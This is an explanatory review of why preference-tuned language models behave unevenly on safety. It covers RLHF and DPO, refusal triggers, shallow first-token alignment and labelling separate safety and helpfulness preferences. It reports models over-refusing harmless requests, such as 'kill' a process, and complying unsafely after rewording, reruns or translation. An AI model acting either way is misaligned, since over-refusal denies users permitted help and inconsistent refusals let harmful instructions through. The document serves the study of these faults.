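# Uneven safety behaviour in preference-tuned language models: separate safety data, separate scores and tests of consistency

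## Preference tuning and the ways safety behaviour can vary

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Preference tuning is one method developers use to turn such a model into an assistant. They train it on judgements of which of two or more responses is better, some made by people and the rest by other AI models. This training affects the model's tone, its usefulness and how it handles requests that could cause harm, but its handling of those requests tends to be uneven. A tuned model can refuse a harmful request in one wording and answer it in another, and it can refuse a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

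### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two continuations of the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave the right name, then went on to internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave only the name and the dates of the two terms in office.

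In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI set out the procedure that later recipes build on. They began by training GPT-3 to imitate good responses that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to answer like an assistant, but a demonstration shows only one acceptable response, not what would make another response worse.

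Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which assigns a single score to a response given its prompt. The labellers' judgements were noisy. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and in a separate experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were not used in training about 70% of the time.

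The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects a score for each response to a choice between two. If response A has the score $r_A$ and response B the score $r_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 2, the higher-scoring response has a $1/(1+e^{-2})$ chance, or about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices more probable, and the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

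The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 5 and 3 are equivalent to scores of 105 and 103, so no particular score marks the point at which a response becomes unsafe. Winning a comparison doesn't show that a response is safe either, because one response still wins when both responses to a dangerous request contain usable instructions.

In the last step the language model writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them in this case, without human labels), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The difficulty is that the reward model is an approximation. It is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and a strong optimiser will find text that scores well for bad reasons, such as long and confident answers that help nobody. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving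 away from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(y\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response, $\pi$ is the model being tuned and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the responses that the tuned model produces. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that has become four times as likely as it was at the start has about 0.14 points subtracted from its reward. Raising $\beta$ keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model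 but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

The reward term is an average over prompts, and nothing in the formula compares the response to one prompt with the response to another. Two wordings of one request count as two prompts. The objective does not reward the model for treating them alike, so any similarity has to come from generalisation. Larsen (2025) makes a similar point in *The Instability of Safety* about repeated runs of one prompt, where preference-based training may not explicitly encourage the same decision each time.

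Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss becomes

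$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The language model's own probabilities now replace the reward scores, and training runs directly on the stored pairs. One side effect may matter for safety. Lambert notes that the probability of both responses in a pair can fall, with the rejected response's probability falling further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behaviour the training pairs never covered.

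Few finished models are trained with preference tuning alone. According to Lambert, recipes in 2026 combine it with supervised training and reinforcement learning on tasks that have checkable answers, often over many rounds, and several developers then train a single final model on the outputs of specialist models. A safety fault in the finished model may therefore come from another stage.

### Refusal, unsafe compliance and over-refusal

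When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had to choose between helpfulness and harmlessness. They prioritised helpfulness during training, because doing otherwise required design decisions that they left to later work. But in the final evaluation they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since these were what they really cared about. Later projects, including *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), had labellers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

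Measuring the result takes more than counting refusals. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used another language model to answer two questions about every response: whether it declines, deflects or avoids the request (refusal), and whether it provides content of practical use to someone who wants to do the harm, such as concrete steps or working code (unsafe compliance). They checked the model's labels against a person's. The labels depend on content regardless of tone, so a stern warning followed by a working method counts as unsafe.

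A response can also neither refuse nor comply unsafely. It may discuss the subject in general terms without including anything usable. Given 370 harmful requests in their original English wording, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4%, complied unsafely with 14.9%, and did neither for at least 13.7%. A model can therefore refuse less often without causing more harm.

Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which the model declines a request that it should answer. In Lambert's example, a user asked an early chat model how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a running program. The model replied that it could not explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". Anthropic's Claude 2.1 gave a similar apology in 2023 to a user who wanted to stop some Python programs. Observers at the time blamed "too much RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lambert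 thinks this is inaccurate, and points instead to the developers' guidelines for the training data and to the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation.

Such cases have become less prominent since then, though Zhou and colleagues still found over-refusals in all five models they tested. Any measure of safety has to count over-refusals, because a model that refused everything would never comply with an unsafe request, but nobody would use it.

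### Wanted and unwanted variation

Developers want some variation in safety behaviour. For example, a tenant who has lost a key might ask how to open the door of their own flat, and someone else might ask how to open a neighbour's door while the neighbour is away. The technique may be identical, but the response should differ because the purpose does. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle by testing models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same underlying task. A well-calibrated model helps fully with the benign version, gives limited help with the ambiguous one, and refuses or redirects the malicious one.

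Safety behaviour should not vary when only the wording of a request or the run changes. "How do I kill a program that has frozen?" and "How do I close a program that has stopped responding?" mean the same thing, so a model that refuses the first and answers the second has reacted to the word "kill". A flip is a change in the safety label of a response when the meaning of the request has not changed.

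In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a rewording may unintentionally change the request. Zhou and colleagues had their judge check whether each reworded prompt kept the original intent. It found that 91.9% of paraphrases did, but only 82.4% of requests recast as indirect or hypothetical questions. Some of those rewordings had softened a harmful request into an abstract one, and a model that answered the softened version more freely was not at fault. These percentages are approximate, since the same judge also scored the responses for safety, but they show that a difference in a model's responses to two wordings is not by itself evidence of a fault.

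Unevenness can show up in several places, and each needs its own test.

The simplest case is one prompt run more than once. A language model normally draws each word at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, small differences in a graphics chip's arithmetic can change the output. Changes in wording are harmless in themselves, but changes in the model's decision about safety matter. Larsen ran each of 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of temperature and seed on four small models, and found that the safety decision changed for 18 to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. All of this variation is unwanted, because the user and the request stay the same.

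Safety behaviour can also vary with how a request is worded. The same request may be paraphrased, asked indirectly or written in a mix of two languages. A request's surface form is its wording and language, as distinct from what it asks for. If the surface form changes but the intent does not, the safety decision should stay the same.

Full translation also belongs here, and it raises the broader question of whether a model is as safe for speakers of one language as for speakers of another. Gaps in safety between languages are unwanted for the same reason as gaps between paraphrases.

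A difference in refusal rates between harm topics can be deliberate policy, since a developer may reasonably set a stricter rule for nerve agents than for song lyrics. Erratic behaviour within a topic is harder to defend. When Larsen examined one of the four models more closely, he found that its decisions were almost perfectly stable on self-harm and least stable on copyright, possibly because it is less obvious that reproducing a protected text counts as harm. The comparison is rough, because he sorted the prompts into topics by keyword and only 15 were about self-harm.

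Finally, safety behaviour can vary with the context around a request: the system prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, or the service in which the model runs. Some context indicates who is asking and why, and should affect the response. For example, a model should be more willing to discuss toxic doses if the system prompt places it in a poison-control centre. Other context gives no such information. Lambert's stock example of a system prompt tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate, which should change its vocabulary but not what it refuses.

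An average safety score cannot show how a model's safety varies across prompts, wordings and runs, because it records the share of responses that were safe but not which prompts, wordings and runs produced the unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-prompt example in which any harm score above zero is unsafe. The two responses score −10 and +5, so the average is −2.5 and the model passes even though one response is unsafe.

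## Finding out why a tuned model behaves unevenly

Knowing which prompts get a bad response doesn't tell a developer what to change. An over-refusal might come from conflicting labels, an alarming word in the prompt, or a policy that doesn't settle the case, and each needs a different fix. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early account that researchers still cite, gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where developers train a model both to help and to avoid harm, and these aims conflict on some prompts. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training didn't cover. Researchers have since proposed three more causes: surface cues, dependence on the first words of the response, and gaps in the written policy. The causes overlap, and several may contribute to one bad response.

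### Helpfulness and safety share one label

Suppose a labeller compares two responses to a dangerous request, one that gives detailed instructions and one that refuses. The labeller would pick the instructions if asked which response is more helpful, but the refusal if asked which is safer. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, uses bomb-making instructions as its example of a response that could count as helpful but is unsafe. If the dataset records only the labeller's choice, a reward model trained on it cannot learn which question the labeller was answering.

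*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to such data with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. For example, a dangerous request might get three responses: usable instructions, a vague answer and a refusal. Suppose 60% of the comparisons are about helpfulness, which ranks them in that order, and 40% are about harmlessness, which reverses it. The instructions then have a Borda count of 0.6, the vague answer 0.5 and the refusal 0.4, so the reward model ranks the instructions first. If the percentages were swapped, it would rank the refusal first. The ranking depends only on the mix of questions and not on how severe the harm is.

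The same paper tests the effect on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. On adversarial prompts, a reward model trained only on harmlessness labels failed 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

Public datasets also conflict with one another. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) estimated how much features of a response change its chance of winning. In votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets is therefore training on conflicting preferences. Movva and colleagues then reversed 1,000 LMArena labels where users had tended to prefer unsafe content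 to a refusal. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities did not measurably decline. Since only the labels changed, this is good experimental evidence that conflicting labels distort a reward model.

Evidence about the finished language model is more mixed. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, started from a model that gave harmless responses 46.7% of the time. DPO on safety pairs alone raised this to 90.4% but lowered the model's win rate for helpfulness from 50% to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness pairs alone raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless rate to 30.0%. They also trained on both kinds of prompt at once, pairing the highest-scoring safe response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring unsafe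 response. This improved both measures, to 99.5% harmless responses and a 54.4% win rate, so some of the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from how developers build the pairs.

The simplest check is an audit of the labels. Pull out the pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies, sort them by where they came from, and count which side wins. If two sources favour opposite sides on similar requests, competing objectives are a likely cause. Where the source is unknown, *Distributional Preference Learning* offers a statistical check. Its reward model gives each response $a$ a mean score $\hat\mu(a)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$, and the share of variation that the responses themselves account for is

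$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}$$

On HH-RLHF this was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both combined. A drop this large after combining datasets suggests that the labellers were answering different questions.

### Safety examples cover less than the model can do

Pretraining text spans far more languages, formats and subjects than a safety dataset does. A model may therefore understand a request in a form it has never seen refused, and answer it as it would any other. *Jailbroken* inferred this from the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and said only that their safety data probably lacked the inputs in question. *SG-Bench* (2024) argued more broadly that safety data cannot cover every type of prompt a model will meet in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the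 problem as unsolved, and gives the example of a language that is uncommon in the model's training data.

Filling the gaps may not be enough. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks? (2026)* describes experiments in which student models imitated either a safe teacher or an unsafe one. On the training tasks, the students learned both about equally well. The errors were identical for drone navigation, and for language-model agents working with customer records they were 1.38 and 1.00, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. On new tasks, imitating the safe teacher was considerably harder. This is direct evidence that safe behaviour can generalise less well than unsafe behaviour, but it comes from agents that copied a teacher. It is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, that the same holds for refusals learned through preference tuning.

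The first step in checking for a coverage gap is to rule out general inability. A model that handles harmless requests well in Swahili but refuses far fewer harmful ones there than in English has a safety gap, whereas one that handles both kinds badly is weak in Swahili overall. The next step is to plot the rate of unsafe compliance against the distance from each test prompt to the nearest safety example. If a coverage gap is the cause, the rate should rise with distance. Conflicting labels, by contrast, cause errors on prompts that the safety data covers well. The most convincing test is to add safety examples from the weak area only, retrain, and see whether the fault shrinks there and stays the same elsewhere.

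### Alarming words stand in for harmful intent

Much of the language in a harmful training prompt is harmless. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Training the model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate refusal with "create a video" and even "Can you help me". They call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

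To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt, changing as little else as possible. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts before safety training. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and still refused 71.4% when ordinary harmless examples carried most of the weight in training. Refusals became rarer as the wording moved away from the original, and in this last case the refusal rate fell to 45.4% with the loosest paraphrases.

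The researchers then changed the harmless half of the training data. When that half was about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model refused 95.8% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 examples built from the triggers instead, it refused 1.0%. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. The model also became somewhat less safe, as its failure rate on one set of harmful prompts rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. The effects would probably not be this large in a commercial model, because no assistant on the market refuses nearly every maths problem. Still, the experiment is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the data themselves and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

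The wording of the refusals in the training data matters as well as the wording of the requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned base models on the same harmful requests and changed only the form of the answers. One version opened with a stock refusal sentence and then explained the reason, and another kept only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of safe questions that resembled harmful ones when trained on the first version, and 71% when trained on explanations alone. After training on the first version, for example, it would not explain how to blow up a balloon. With explanations alone, compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. The stock sentence probably causes more refusals of safe questions because it is the same for every request, so the model can learn to produce it in response to words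 like "blow up". In another comparison, models complied with 80% of the safe questions when the explanations named the requested act, and 66% when they referred only to "such a request".

It is less clear why a model over-refuses even when the training set includes look-alikes with correct, helpful answers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, propose an explanation based on gradients, the quantities that determine how a training example changes the model's parameters. For a harmless look-alike $x$, define the model's leaning towards refusal as

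$$m=\log p(\text{refusal}\mid x)-\log p(\text{helpful answer}\mid x)$$

Let $h$ be the average gradient of the harmful examples, and let $g_R$ and $g_H$ be the look-alike's gradients when the target is a refusal and a helpful answer, respectively. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the harmful examples changes $m$ by about $\eta\,(g_R\cdot h-g_H\cdot h)$. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful gradients resembled $g_R$ more than $g_H$. Training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore tends to make it more likely to refuse the look-alike too, even though the look-alike is labelled correctly. Chen and colleagues also found that harmful prompts and look-alikes form visibly separate groups in the model's middle layers but overlap in the deeper ones.

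These measurements come from one old model, and their link to over-refusal is mostly inferred. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces the problem back to pretraining, where the base model learns a similarity between toxic prompts and prompts that only sound toxic. The two accounts are compatible, because pretraining may create the similarity and safety training may then extend refusals from toxic prompts to the ones that only sound toxic.

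A practitioner can check for surface cues by writing each test request in four versions, crossing harmless or harmful intent with alarming or neutral wording. The two questions about a frozen program, one using "kill" and the other "close", would be one harmless pair. If the refusal rate follows the wording more than the intent, the model is relying on cues. It also helps to run the same prompts on the model as it was before safety training. Xue and colleagues' starting figure of 3.6%, for example, shows that the cleaned-up prompts didn't already look harmful to the model. The practitioner can also compare failures by their distance from the training data. Over-refusals caused by cues should be most common close to the harmful training prompts, while a coverage gap shows up as unsafe compliance far from them.

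### The first words carry much of the decision

Kim and Kim also varied the position of the stock refusal sentence in the training answers. The model answered 39% of the safe questions when the sentence came at the start, 58% when it came in the middle and 60% when it came at the end. The opening of the training answers seems to matter in particular.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The untuned base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the same instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", because text that begins that way rarely goes on to help.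 They also compared the two models token by token on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between their next-token predictions was concentrated at the start.

They suggest that ordinary training leads to this. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never opens by complying, so training rarely penalises the unsafe text that would follow. If they are right, one unlucky random draw at the start of a response could turn a refusal into unsafe compliance, which might explain some of the flips between runs of the same prompt.

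The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) tested openings on a newer model, Olmo-3-7B. They gave the base version, which had no preference tuning, 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, and sampled eight responses to each. When the response began with a space and "Okay,", the model refused the unsafe prompts 38.3% of the time and gave harmful responses 42.4% of the time. When they replaced the space before "Okay," with a full stop and a paragraph break, refusals rose to 81.9% and harmful responses fell to 0.2%. Refusals of the safe prompts fell from 9.2% to 4.3%, so the model also became better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. By contrast, opening with "I'm sorry" led it to refuse both kinds.

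The paragraph break's effect may come from associations in Olmo's training data, in part of which 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples open with "Okay". After the paragraph break, the model tended to write about 600 tokens, reasoning about what the user wanted before answering, compared with about 140 after the space. By editing the training data and retraining, Wang and colleagues showed that such associations cause the model's gains in mathematics. They did not repeat the edit for refusals, and showed only that the model's internal states there resemble those for reasoning text. Two Qwen3 base models refused fewer unsafe prompts with the paragraph break, so the benefit did not carry over to them. The experiment shows that an opening can greatly change what follows, but not that preference tuning creates this dependence, since Olmo had not yet been preference-tuned.

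A model may also register danger after the start of its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that internal signs of a safety judgement grow stronger as a response continues, though they show clearly only at certain tokens, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the internal refusal signal drops around the first generated token in some reasoning models. One of them, R1-8B, showed a similar drop on harmless prompts, so the drop alone is a poor warning sign.

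A first check is to run one prompt many times and group the responses by their first few words. If nearly all the responses in a group get the same safety label, and the labels differ between groups, the opening is at least a good predictor of the label. But the opening may only reflect a decision the model had already made from the prompt. To test whether the opening itself affects the label, the tester needs to hold the prompt fixed and set the opening, as Wang and colleagues did.

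### The written policy leaves cases undecided

Some unevenness starts before training, in the policy that defines a good response for labellers. For example, a user might ask for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral at the end. This request sets the principle of creative freedom against that of responsibility towards young people. If the policy doesn't rank the two principles, labellers will choose for themselves, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the training algorithm also ends up settling the conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that labellers often disagreed over whether a refusal was the better response, and even over which of two refusals was better.

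The shoplifting story is one of more than 300,000 scenarios that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, each forcing a choice between two legitimate values. They put the scenarios to twelve models and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five fell short of it in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where they disagreed sharply with one another. When models that share a specification behave differently and none of them satisfies it, the specification itself may be at fault, and the researchers found principles that contradict each other when they read such cases. Even the three models acting as judges agreed only moderately on what the specification required. The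 evidence is correlational, and because the scenarios were built to be difficult, the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) tested whether disagreement between labelling methods affects the trained model. They used one language model to label the same 443 pairs in two ways. In the first, it judged each response directly from one-sentence descriptions of the rules. In the second, it answered narrower questions with set definitions, such as whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions, and fixed rules turned its answers into a verdict. The two methods disagreed on 93 pairs. Gemma-4-12B refused 45.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after training on the direct judgements and 40.5% after training on the rule-based labels, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. So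 applying the same policy in two ways can produce measurably different models, although the comparison was exploratory and used pairs that the rule-based method had helped to select. The written rules also failed to cover 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers, mostly because the topic was outside the listed categories.

To check for this cause, developers can ask several labellers to judge the disputed cases on safety alone and cite the clause that decided each one. If the labellers now agree, the original labels probably mixed helpfulness with safety. If they still disagree, and cite different clauses or read the same clause differently, the policy needs rewriting. If they agree with one another but not with the training data, the old labels are wrong and the policy can stay.

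## Collecting safety preferences apart from helpfulness preferences

Labellers can give separate judgements of helpfulness and safety for the same responses. Much of the public evidence on this approach comes from a group at Peking University, which built BeaverTails and Safe RLHF in 2023 and PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. The three projects share researchers and methods, so they corroborate one another less than independent studies would.

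### From a written policy to two rankings

Before anyone labels a response, the developer needs a written policy. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two used at OpenAI. A content policy defined which requests counted as unsafe, and a behaviour policy set out how the model should respond to each kind. The model should briefly refuse a request for malware, reply with empathy to a user who asks about suicide methods without giving any, and fully help a user who wants a hateful passage classified. Gaps in such instructions affect the data. In one experiment, some labellers preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

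The policy also needs a list of harms. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used 14 categories, including privacy violation, self-harm, animal abuse and misinformation about ethics, law and safety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to 19 and added three levels of severity. People can deal with minor harm themselves. Moderate harm needs a government or professional body to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. Under cybercrime, for example, an online prank is minor, hacking a small firm's servers is moderate, and hacking vital national infrastructure is severe. The categories overlap (economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55), so a labeller may assign several to one response.

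The next step is to choose prompts, which should include harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. Most BeaverTails prompts come from questions that people wrote to provoke an AI system, so the dataset is a poor source of examples for reducing over-refusal. Language models wrote 77.6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using safety rules and sample questions for each category. Mu and colleagues aimed for a balanced training set, with 2,679 prompts that called for full help, many of them borderline, and 2,679 that called for a firm refusal. Another 513 called for a gentler refusal. Dai and colleagues changed the mix before each of three training rounds, and from the second round they added prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the latest model.

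The model then writes several responses to each prompt. Dai and colleagues collected three to six, which gave 3 to 15 comparisons per prompt. The responses have to differ enough for a comparison to be informative, but raising the temperature can produce garbled text. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues generated one response and then ten more. They kept the three least similar to the first, discarded any that were garbled, and paired the first response with one of those left, chosen at random.

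Labellers first mark each response as safe or unsafe. They judge it together with the question, because a good response can defuse a harmful question. If a user makes a hateful claim about an ethnic group, "I agree" is unsafe and a rebuttal is safe. In BeaverTails, a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the dataset's 14 harm categories.

Finally, the BeaverTails labellers ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For the helpfulness ranking, Ji and colleagues told them to ignore law and morality and consider only how well each response did what the user wanted. For the harmlessness ranking, every safe response had to rank above every unsafe one, and safe responses that offered advice or explained the law ranked above bare refusals.

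Dai and colleagues give an example in which the two rankings point in opposite directions. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B follows the instruction more fully and has a better structure. The labels are as follows:

| Question put to the labeller | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is A safe? | Yes |
| Is B safe? | No |
| Which is more helpful? | B |
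| Which is less harmful? | A |

A single overall label would have kept only one of the third and fourth answers. Anyone who reuses the data should check the order of the pairs, because the "winner" in Dai and colleagues' harm dataset is the more harmful response. B therefore comes first in the helpfulness dataset because it is more helpful, and first in the harm dataset because it is more harmful.

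The rankings cannot replace the safe and unsafe labels, because a response can be ranked as less harmful and still be unsafe. In one PKU-SafeRLHF pair, a user asks how to break into a government database, and both responses suggest ways to do it. The labellers marked both responses as unsafe and the harm as severe. They ranked the more detailed response as more helpful and the other as less harmful.

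### How much separate questions improve the labels

To compare separate preferences with a single overall preference, Dai and colleagues also had the responses from their first round labelled with one overall preference. Labellers agreed on 61.65% of these comparisons, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the questions were separate. Random guessing would give about 50% agreement. The researchers also approved at least 90% of the separate labels they inspected, but less than 80% of the single ones. The approval rates are weaker evidence because 90% was also the pass mark for accepting a batch.

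In the larger BeaverTails release, which has 333,963 labelled question-and-response pairs, labellers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as Dai and colleagues found for a single label. This suggests that a gain of five to seven points may not carry over to other labellers and data. It doesn't contradict their result, because nobody gave the BeaverTails responses a single label for comparison.

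Labellers found it much easier to agree on whether a response was safe. They agreed 81.68% of the time in the same release, compared with about 51% expected from guessing in proportion to the two labels. This is a good reason to settle the safety label before the ranking. In the first two weeks of BeaverTails, labellers did both in one pass and disagreed with the researchers so often about what was harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages and had labellers check each of the 14 categories. Agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

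Whether separate labels also produce a better model is harder to establish. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues labelled the same pairs both ways and trained three small models, each a Llama model tuned to follow instructions. These are the trained models' win rates against their own starting versions:

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, single label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
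|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, though for Alpaca 1 the difference in harmlessness was negligible. But the training method changed along with the labels. The single labels were used in ordinary reinforcement learning and the separate ones in Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on harm during training, so some or all of the gain may come from that adjustment. A similar experiment with BeaverTails has the same flaw. A cleaner test would train both versions with the same algorithm, combining the two separate scores at a fixed ratio.

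### Refusals that nobody ranked low

Asking about safety and helpfulness separately doesn't help if the responses are badly chosen. Mu and colleagues found this when they collected human safety data as a baseline for their method. The labellers, who knew the policies and had done similar work for months, sampled four responses to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. For harmful requests, a perfect refusal got a 7 and a response with forbidden content got a 1. The instructions asked for diverse responses but did not specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among the four.

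The trained model refused every harmless prompt in the test set, and it also had a perfect safety score.

Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses. Suppose there are 300 harmful prompts, each with a refusal rated highest, and 300 harmless ones, of which 100 have a refusal rated low. The reward model then has 300 examples of a good refusal and 100 of a bad one. The data for the other 200 harmless prompts contain no evidence that refusing is wrong. Mu and colleagues found the same three-to-one ratio in their data. Their reward model scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as high as helpful responses, so the language model lost very little reward by refusing everything. Safety data caused this even though it made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data.

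To repair the dataset, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15% of harmless prompts in a human evaluation. So the missing refusals explain the collapse, but probably not all of the over-refusal.

Mu and colleagues noticed the fault only after reinforcement learning had finished. Two checks that take less compute and can be run before that stage would probably have caught it. One is to count how many harmless prompts have a low-ranked refusal and how many harmful prompts have a high-ranked refusal. The other is to give the reward model a set of harmless prompts, each with a refusal and a helpful response, and see whether it scores the helpful response clearly higher.

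### Prompts that leave no room for a helpful response

Sometimes the prompt limits the data. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues examined this with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and from HelpSteer2, a dataset of ordinary requests. They sampled 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt. One model rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked it as safe or unsafe. Each training pair set the highest-scoring safe response against the lowest-scoring unsafe one, or against the lowest-scoring safe one if every response was safe.

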